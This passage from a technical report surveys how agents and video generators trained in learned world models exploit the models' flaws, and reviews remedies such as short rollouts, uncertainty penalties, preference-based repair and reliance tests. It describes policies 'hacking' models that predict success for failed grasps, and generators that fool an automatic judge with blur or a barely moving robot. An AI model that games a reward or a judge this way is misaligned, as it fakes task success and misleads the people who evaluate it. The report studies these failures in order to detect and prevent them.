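Sommer and Schilling report that the false grasps became much rarer in LeWorldModel. Its success rate rose by only 2.3 percentage points, however, which is three or four of the 150 tasks on which they tested each trained planner and could be chance. PLDM gained more, but Sommer and Schilling describe the false grasps only for LeWorldModel, so some of PLDM's gain may come from correcting other errors.

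Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds of correction and kept the one that did better on a separate set of tasks for each model. This was the first round for LeWorldModel (93.0% against 92.75%) and the second for PLDM (90.3% against 83.3%), so a single round may have done little for PLDM. They acknowledge that they can't predict when exploitation will return.

The gap between the planner's predicted and actual success is unknown because no predicted success rates are given. The planner may also not have favored grasps that miss. If the model predicts success for every grasp near the cube, the planner cannot distinguish good grasps from bad ones, so some of the grasps it chooses will miss.

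A clearer example of harm comes from the previous section's model trained on human demonstrations, which often predicted success for missed grasps. Yin and colleagues took a robot policy learned from fewer than ten demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning inside video world models. Training in the model built from the robot's own play raised the real robot's success rate by up to 65%, and the robot learned to recover from mistakes. Training in the model built from demonstrations produced smaller gains and became unstable. The policy began to "hack" the model in cases where the model predicted success for failed attempts, and the real robot's success rate fell.

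This comes closest to the strict definition of exploitation, because the real success rate fell while training pushed the policy toward higher rewards in the model. Yin and colleagues did not try to repair that model, but their comparison suggests that the difference came from the training data.

*HaWMPO* (2026) addresses the same problem with a detector that gives rollouts a hallucination score for use in training.

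### When the generator learns to please a judge

A related problem arises when developers use reinforcement learning to improve the video model itself. The model generates videos, an automatic judge scores them, and the developers adjust the model to produce more videos like the high-scoring ones. The model can earn a high score without showing the task done properly.

*Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways this happens in robot videos. Blur, shadow or an obstruction may hide a physical defect, the robot may barely move, or the background may lose detail. A video may also appear to fulfill the instruction while breaking the laws of physics. One video with a hidden defect scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality.

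Training here changes the generator, not a policy that acts in it, so no agent is exploiting a learned world. The evidence that training caused these defects is also indirect. Li and colleagues report that scores stayed within a narrow range during training, and they found the defects by examining individual high-scoring videos.

The problem could still affect agents later. If a developer trained a robot policy in a video model that had learned to blur failed grasps, the policy might never observe its own mistakes. This is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested.

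### Agents that did well outside

Training in a flawed world model often works. *WoVR* compares several ways of improving a robot policy that has learned from demonstrations. On a set of simulated tasks, the policy initially succeeded 40.5% of the time. Each method was then allowed 2,500 attempts per group of tasks in the same simulator used for testing. Reinforcement learning directly on these attempts raised the success rate to 44.6%. Using the attempts to train a video world model, and then training the policy in that model, raised it to 69.5%. A learned model can generate as much practice as the developer has computing power for, and here the benefit of the extra practice outweighed the harm from the model's errors.

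WoVR includes several measures against hallucination, but an earlier method without them, called WMPO, also helped. The researchers tested each policy on two real robot arms, with three tasks per arm and 30 attempts per task:

| Policy | Successes on the Franka arm, out of 90 | Successes on the AgileX arm, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in a world model | 46 | 14 |
| After WMPO | 58 | 17 |
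| After WoVR | 72 | 26 |

WMPO improved the average on the Franka arm and made little difference to the average on the AgileX arm. If policies routinely learned to exploit their world models, at least one of these averages should have gotten worse. On the longest simulated tasks, WMPO left the success rate unchanged at 13.8%, while WoVR raised it to 35.8%. *WoVR* attributes WMPO's weak results to an unreliable world model. This is plausible, because errors build up in longer rollouts, but the success rates don't show whether the policy exploited the model or just learned nothing useful from it.

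WoVR tested its world model on simulated tasks in comparatively long rollouts of up to 512 frames. The visual difference from the real frames, measured by a standard score, grew from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.091 over 512.

Conventional simulators have flaws too. *World-Gymnast* (2026) trained robot policies by reinforcement learning in a learned world model called WorldGym and compared them with a policy trained in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator. It concludes that training in SIMPLER was less suitable for use on a real robot. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) shows that a learned model can also generate failures when the robot's actions are wrong, but its evidence for this is example videos, which don't show how often it does so.

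Alonso and colleagues first used DIAMOND, the diffusion model behind the generated *Counter-Strike* map, to train Atari agents. For each of 26 games, they trained the model on 100,000 actions of real play, or about two hours. The agents trained only on generated frames and then played the real games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the agents averaged 1.46 and beat the human score in 11 games.

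But long-rollout flaws had little chance to develop under these conditions. Each imagined rollout lasted 15 steps, or about one second of play. Training also alternated between the generated game and the real one, so whenever the agent learned a false rule, the next batch of real play could help correct the model.

Dreamer 4 is a harder test because its agent could not play the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a video world model of Minecraft on about 2,500 hours of recorded play. The agent first learned to imitate the recordings and then improved by reinforcement learning in generated rollouts. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. Finding a diamond can take more than 20,000 actions, and no earlier agent learning only from recordings had done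 so.

These results show that skills learned in a generated version of Minecraft can work in the real game. The agent may still have picked up bad habits, since its low success rate doesn't rule them out. The imagined rollouts also started from moments in the recordings, so the agent never had to play through an hour of Minecraft generated by a model whose context window covers just under ten seconds.

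SIMA 2, the successor to the agent that opened colored doors in a Genie 2 world, comes closest to training in a Genie-style world. Google DeepMind announced it in November 2025 and reported that it could navigate newly generated Genie 3 worlds and follow instructions there. The company also said that SIMA 2 had begun to improve by practicing in such worlds, with Gemini setting tasks and estimating rewards. This shows that an agent can learn something in a Genie world. To check whether this learning transfers, researchers would have to test the agent in a conventional game before and after that practice, and no such comparison seems to be public.

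### No known case with forgetting or drift

No published experiment seems to show an agent learning to use forgetting or drift in a Genie-style world. The known cases of using forgetting involve people, such as the Oasis player who recommended looking at the sky to teleport. The humanoid's exploits appeared within 6.4-second rollouts, and the missed grasps appeared within 25-step plans.

The robot dog comes closest to an example. Amigo and colleagues trained one of its policies entirely inside a small recurrent model. When a rollout started with the cube out of view, this model kept making the cube appear, a failure of object permanence. The policy failed in all ten attempts on the real robot. The policy might have learned to wait for a cube to appear, but the researchers don't report this, and the small model was also worse than the video model in other ways.

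A policy trained in the large video model learned to search for a cube. When the cube was out of view, the robot backed up to the goal area and turned in a full circle until it found the cube. It scored in 9 of 10 attempts. An agent can therefore learn in a generated world that objects it can't see still exist.

This model's context window held 96 frames, enough for a whole episode of 32 recorded frames and 64 generated ones, so the model never lost a frame that showed the cube. A long Genie session would not have this advantage. In much longer episodes with the same window, searching might have helped less.

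The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that agents don't learn such habits. Most of the agents described here trained in rollouts too short for forgetting to matter. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent trained in rollouts of up to a minute, but its model generated only latents for a single room. Researchers could also miss such a habit, because an agent that looks away from enemies in the real game would get a low score, which a paper might report simply as poor transfer. Amigo and colleagues could identify the exploits they reported because a teleporting box is obvious on video.

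A more direct test would be to train copies of an agent in the same open model, setting the model's context window to a different length for each copy. If the agents learned to exploit the model's forgetting, as in the vanishing-enemy example, those trained with longer windows should look away for longer. Researchers could then check whether the agents still did this in the real game.

There also seems to be no documented case of an agent carrying such a habit into everyday use. Amigo and colleagues ran exploiting policies on a real robot, but deliberately, to collect data for the repairs.

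In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) mention a real accident when discussing model exploitation. A robotaxi failed to account for a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving, dragging the person along. This resembles a failure of object permanence, and it shows how dangerous a wrong model of the surroundings can be. But they do not claim that the car had trained in a generated world, so the accident is not evidence that an agent learned from a generator's flaws to ignore hidden people.

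## What keeps an agent from learning the flaws, and how well does it work?

Researchers developed most remedies before these video models existed, for small learned models that predict a simulated robot's positions and speeds instead of video frames. Few have tested them on generated video. The previous section described two remedies, a higher sampling temperature and new recordings of the exploiting policy. Others limit how the agent uses the model, correct the model itself, or handle part of the world outside the model.

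### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which keeps rollouts short. The program repeatedly picks a random moment from the agent's real experience, has the learned model continue from there for $k$ steps under the current policy, and saves the result as training data. Between rounds, the agent acts in the real environment to collect new starting points and new data for the model.

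Each of these short branches starts with no accumulated error. In the recursion from the section on degradation, with $c = 0.001$ and $L = 1.01$, the error is 0.99 after 240 steps but 0.016 after 15. A video model could also start each branch with a context window full of real frames. In the vanishing-enemy example, an agent that practices in one-second branches can't look away for the four seconds it takes the model to forget the enemy.

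Very short branches have a cost too, because they mostly show the agent situations that an older policy got into. Let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's average error per step and $\epsilon_\pi$ the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since it collected the real data. Janner and colleagues prove that the real return can fall below the return estimated from the branches by at most an amount that simplifies to

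$$2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. The first term shrinks as the branches get longer, and the second grows. One more step improves the bound only while $\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.09$, the best length is 11 steps, and if $\epsilon_m$ exceeds 0.1, it is zero. The formula explains the trade-off but guarantees very little. With these numbers and rewards of at most 1, it allows a gap of almost 2,000, although no return can exceed 100.

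On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that the same learning algorithm without a model reached in 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the branch length from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step branches kept much of the benefit, 200-step branches did worse, and 500-step branches were too inaccurate to learn from.

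Janner and colleagues also checked for model exploitation by running a trained Hopper policy in both the model and the real task. The two returns were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. A policy that exploited the model would normally get a higher return in the model than in the real task.

This is good evidence for MBPO as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of short branches, because MBPO has two other safeguards. It trains several models and picks one at random for each step, so a policy can't rely on a flaw that only one of them has. It also keeps collecting real data, which can correct a false rule. Short branches alone don't help with flaws that appear immediately, such as the mid-air jump in DIAMOND's *Counter-Strike* model, which takes a single key press.

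### Why short rollouts struggle with long tasks

An agent that practices for 15 steps at a time will almost never experience a reward that takes thousands of actions to earn, such as a diamond in Minecraft. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) works out the extreme case, in which the length of the branched rollouts shrinks to zero and the best policy maximizes only immediate reward.

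MBPO therefore trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the return that follows each action. When a branch ends, the critic's estimate stands in for the rest of the episode. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the method trusts the model only near states the agent has visited and leaves the rest of the long-term planning to the critic. If action $a$ in state $s$ earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, where the policy would choose $a'$, training moves the critic's estimate $Q$ according to

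$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Repeated updates carry the value of a distant reward backward, one step at a time, through overlapping branches. This requires real data from the whole route. A 15-step branch won't reach a diamond unless some recording comes close to one.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem at the end of a branch. Some states can be reached only on the last step, so they appear in the update as $s'$ but never as $s$. Training therefore uses the critic's estimates for these states without ever correcting them, and the policy learns to reach whichever of the states the critic overrates.

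Sims and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. Most of the agents trained on fixed recordings then failed completely, although removing the model's errors should have improved them. In one walking task, false rewards would have had to be around 100 million to explain the critic's estimates, but the rewards the agents actually received stayed below 10. An agent can therefore learn badly wrong values from short rollouts even when the model is perfect. Their proposed remedy, RAVL, makes the critic's estimates more pessimistic, and it also worked with the true simulator. MBPO is probably less vulnerable because its agent returns to the real environment and can find out that an overrated state is worthless.

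Short rollouts also don't satisfy the safety condition in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. The safe horizon limits how far ahead the agent values rewards, not how long a rollout lasts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon is 100 steps even if every rollout lasts only 15. A developer could lower $\gamma$ as well, but then the agent would have less reason to work toward distant rewards.

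### Penalties for uncertain predictions

Another approach allows the agent to go anywhere in the learned world but charges it for going where the model is unreliable. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) replace the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is an estimate of the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They prove that if $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalized world is never higher than its real return. The price can be steep. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the proof calls for $\lambda = 99$, so a possible error of 1% costs the agent nearly a full step's reward.

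Nobody knows the true error in practice, so Yu and colleagues estimate it. They train several models, each of which predicts the next state and a spread around it, and use the largest spread as $u$. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave $\lambda$ for the developer to choose.

MOPO outscored MBPO on 11 of 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots, with neither method allowed to collect new data. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO 23.5. In another test, the recordings showed a four-legged robot running straight ahead, but the reward was for running at a 30-degree angle. MOPO's return was 2,531, compared with 14 for MBPO and 2,312 for the best recorded attempt. A penalty can therefore leave the agent enough freedom to learn something new.

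The penalty may have worked for a reason other than preventing exploitation. Sims and colleagues argue that such penalties help mostly by keeping the agent away from end-of-branch states whose values the critic never learns.

*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard limit instead of a gradual penalty. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL compares the predictions of several models and classifies an action in a given state as unknown if the predictions differ by more than a threshold. The agent then enters HALT, a permanent state with a large negative reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends the rollout in unreliable regions but leaves out the negative reward. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground.

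All of these methods miss an error that the model makes confidently and repeatably. In the vanishing-enemy example, the enemy disappears with probability $q$, and the spread of this yes-or-no outcome is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The spread is 0.5 at $q = 0.5$, where looking away doesn't yet benefit the agent, 0.3 at $q = 0.9$, and zero at $q = 1$, where the trick always works. A penalty based on predicted spread is therefore smallest for the flaw that works most reliably. Comparing several models helps if they have learned different rules, but models trained on the same recordings may all have learned that the jump key lifts the player. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a confidently wrong stand-in for the world can be worse than none.

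### Can video models estimate their own errors?

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots, but it uses a learned model of the robot's dynamics rather than a video generator. Mei, Yin and colleagues write in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) that training several copies of a video generator usually takes too much compute, because each has billions of parameters.

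C³ needs only one video model and an additional network called a probe. The probe receives the video model's internal features and the action, and estimates for each small part of the latent frame the probability $\hat q$ that it lies within a chosen distance of its real counterpart. During training, the program compares the generated video with the recording and sets $y$ to 1 if that part is accurate and to 0 if not. In one version, the probe's loss is the Brier score, $(\hat q - y)^2$, which penalizes overconfidence. If a prediction is right 70% of the time, an estimate of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.21, while an estimate of 1 gives 0.30.

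Mei and colleagues trained C³ on videos of robot arms. Its confidence tended to be lower where the error was larger, and it detected unfamiliar conditions on a real arm. The probe has an advantage over an ensemble because it learns from errors that the video model actually made. If the recordings contain many missed grasps that the model keeps showing as successes, the probe could learn to distrust those successes, but it can't learn this from recordings with no missed grasps.

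*Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that methods of this kind guarantee well-calibrated estimates only within the training distribution, which an agent seeking reward may soon leave. Even within that distribution, calibration holds only on average. If one in ten predictions made with 90% confidence is wrong, an agent could learn to favor actions for which the errors increase its reward. The predictions for its chosen actions would then be right less than 90% of the time.

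The confidence map also has to be reduced to a single number to serve as a penalty. If that number is an average and a key takes up 5 of a frame's 1,000 parts, the key's disappearance hardly changes it. The penalty may also be brief, because once the key has been missing for a few frames, further frames without it are easy to predict. An opponent's unpredictable movements lower confidence just as a hallucination does, so the agent might learn to avoid opponents.

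*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) addresses the last of these problems by separating uncertainty inherent in the outcome from uncertainty due to gaps in what the model has learned. But its method is for text-to-video models and gives one estimate for a whole task, which is too coarse for penalizing individual actions. Video models can supply an uncertainty estimate, but no published experiment seems to have used C³'s estimates to penalize an agent and then tested whether the agent exploited the world model less.

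### Repairing the model with preferences

Penalties discourage the agent from using a flaw but leave the flaw in place. RENEW, by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, is meant to remove it. They observe that people who can't demonstrate a task can still recognize that an object has passed through a wall, so the method has people choose the more realistic of two short rollouts.

The wording of the question affects which rollout people prefer. In one example, a rollout reaches the exit of a maze in seven steps, and another reaches it in three by clipping through a wall. A person asked which rollout is better at the task may choose the one that clips through the wall, and training on that answer would reinforce the exploit. Asking which is more physically realistic should lead them to choose the seven-step rollout instead.

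To learn from the answers, the program calculates how probable each rollout is according to the model. For a rollout $\sigma$ with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, this is

$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log \hat{\mathcal{T}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{T}}$ is the learned rule by which the world changes. The model's predicted chance that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is then

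$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

Training raises the predicted probability of people's answers, which makes realistic changes more likely and unrealistic ones less likely. Language-model developers use the same kind of comparison to train a reward model, but here it trains the world model.

Asking questions at random would waste most of the answers on things the model already predicts well, so RENEW trains three models and starts rollouts more often from states where the models' predictions differ. It measures these differences again after each round of training. In the experiments, each rollout lasted a single step, because errors in longer rollouts can make the comparison uninformative.

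A program, not people, provided all of what the method calls human feedback. The program knew the true rules and always chose the prediction closer to the truth. The worlds were small puzzles and two simple control tasks.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained models from scratch using randomly chosen questions. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the error was 0.0181 with a million answers and 0.0198 with 1,000 recorded moves, so one recorded move was about as useful as a thousand answers. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than 2,700 hours to give a million.

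Correcting a model that has already learned most of the rules takes far fewer answers. In the main test of repair, each model trained on 500 recorded moves in a maze and then received 1,600 answers, which would take about four and a half hours to give at the same pace. The table shows the percentage of moves whose result the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten training runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
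|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Repair helped at every maze size, but RENEW's advantage over random questions shrank from 6.8 percentage points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest, where the margins of error overlap. The two methods also did about equally well on mazes after 100,000 answers. With the same number of answers, RENEW roughly halved the remaining error on a 3 × 3 sliding puzzle, from 0.419 to 0.207. On Sokoban, random questions raised the trained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026.

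RENEW did not always help more than random questions, which gave lower errors on both control tasks when each question had two candidate predictions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that differences between models are a less reliable sign of error in worlds with continuous states.

None of these experiments trained an agent in the repaired model, so they show that wrong predictions decreased but not whether exploitation did. In the 20 × 20 maze, about 5% of the predictions were still wrong, and an agent might be able to exploit even one false gap in a wall. RENEW also shares the weakness of uncertainty penalties. If all three models wrongly predict that a wall is open, the program is unlikely to query it.

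Using RENEW on an interactive video world model would require further changes. A diffusion model doesn't directly give the probability of a frame, so the program would have to approximate $\ell$. A single-step comparison also can't show that a house changed while the player was looking at the sky. People would have to watch the whole sequence, and it would be harder to tell from each answer which step was wrong.

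### Keeping score outside the generator

*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) notes that robotics researchers often have a vision-language model rate the generated videos. If the generator shows a missed grasp as a success, the rating will probably be high.

An alternative is to keep the facts that matter for the task in a conventional program, such as a game engine, a 3D scene or a list of rules and variables. The program tracks where the key is and whether the door is locked, and it gives a reward only when its own record shows that the agent has opened the door. The generator only draws the scene. If the key disappears from the picture, it still exists in the program, and if the generator draws the door open by mistake, the agent gets no reward.

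Taking only the reward from such a record would not be enough. In Take Cover, the *Doom* scenario in which the monsters never fired, the agent was rewarded for staying alive. Even with a perfectly accurate reward, it would have received the maximum score, because nothing in the learned world was killing it. The external program must also determine when the monsters fire and whether they hit.

In the vanishing-enemy example, the program would keep the enemy in place and aiming while the agent looks away. Looking away would then win 20% of fights, as in the real game, and the agent would learn to take cover. But the picture may still show an empty corridor when the agent looks back. An agent that often gets shot by enemies it can't see might learn to rely less on what it sees, which would be another bad habit in the real game. An external record also doesn't remove visual cues, so the agent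 could still use drift to tell how much time has passed.

So it matters how well the picture follows the record. The rule engine in the locked-chest test greatly improved the generated endings, but no agent was learning from them. No published experiment seems to have compared two agents trained in the same generated world, one with rewards from the frames and one with rewards from an external record.

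The need for written rules also limits the approach. For a task that depends on detailed physics, such as folding a shirt, the rules would amount to a conventional simulator. A program could instead fill in the record by checking the generated frames, as Gemini does with Genie 4, but then the generator's mistakes would get into the record. External state is most practical when the task depends on only a few clear facts.

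### Testing a trained agent for reliance

The most direct test is to run the agent in its intended environment and compare its return there with its return in the generated world. Many researchers have done this, including Ha and Schmidhuber with *Doom* and Janner and colleagues with Hopper. Yang proposes making the test routine. Agents would train mostly in the world model and occasionally run in the real world, and the results would be used to improve both the agent and the model.

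A fall in return shows that something did not transfer, but not why. The real images may look different, or the controls may respond differently. Small tests can also miss a fall. With 10 attempts in each world, chance alone makes the difference between two success rates vary by almost 20 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 70% would go unnoticed. With 400 attempts in each, it varies by about 3 points. Many worlds that users create by typing a prompt into Genie have no real counterpart, so a developer would have to rebuild the task in a conventional simulator before running the test.

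A more specific test keeps the task and the trained agent fixed and changes the generator's memory. Suppose an agent has learned to look away for four seconds in a world with a three-second context window, where it wins 92% of its fights. In a model that keeps the enemy in memory for ten seconds, its success rate would fall to 20%, while an agent that takes cover would win 80% in both. Agents don't usually do worse when their world becomes more accurate, so such a drop would suggest that the agent had been exploiting the short memory. Nobody seems to have run this test on an interactive video world model.

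Sims and colleagues blended a learned model's predictions with those of the true simulator and retrained the agent for each blend. The agents got worse as the blend became more accurate, but the critic's untrained estimates caused this, not reliance on the model's flaws. Testing a finished agent without further training avoids confusing these two causes.

Researchers could also test the agent in a different generator, where a trick that relies on the first one's flaws should stop working. They would not need to suspect a particular flaw in advance. But two generators trained on similar videos may share a flaw, such as grasps that always succeed, and the agent would then pass the test without having learned to grasp.

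If researchers suspect that an agent relies on a particular flaw, they can remove the flaw and measure how much the agent's return falls. Earlier experiments did this for features of conventional games. Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard in *Sonic*, though during training, and Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun. No one seems to have done the same for a flaw produced by a video generator.

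Such an experiment would need a second agent for comparison, because removing an artifact can change the picture in other ways. To test whether an agent uses drift as a clock, for example, the researchers could replace the blurry frames with sharp ones, but sharper frames might help or confuse any agent. If $J$ is the return with the artifact and $J^-$ the return without it, the measure of reliance is

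$$(J_{\text{generated}} - J^-_{\text{generated}}) - (J_{\text{real}} - J^-_{\text{real}})$$

where the subscripts show where each agent was trained. In the vanishing-enemy example, stopping enemies from vanishing costs the agent from the generated game 72 percentage points and the agent from the real game nothing.

The reverse experiment may be easier. Researchers could gradually blur the real game's picture as the generator would. If the agent starts to retreat whenever the blur reaches the level it usually has at 30 seconds, even when only five seconds have passed, it has been using the blur to tell the time.
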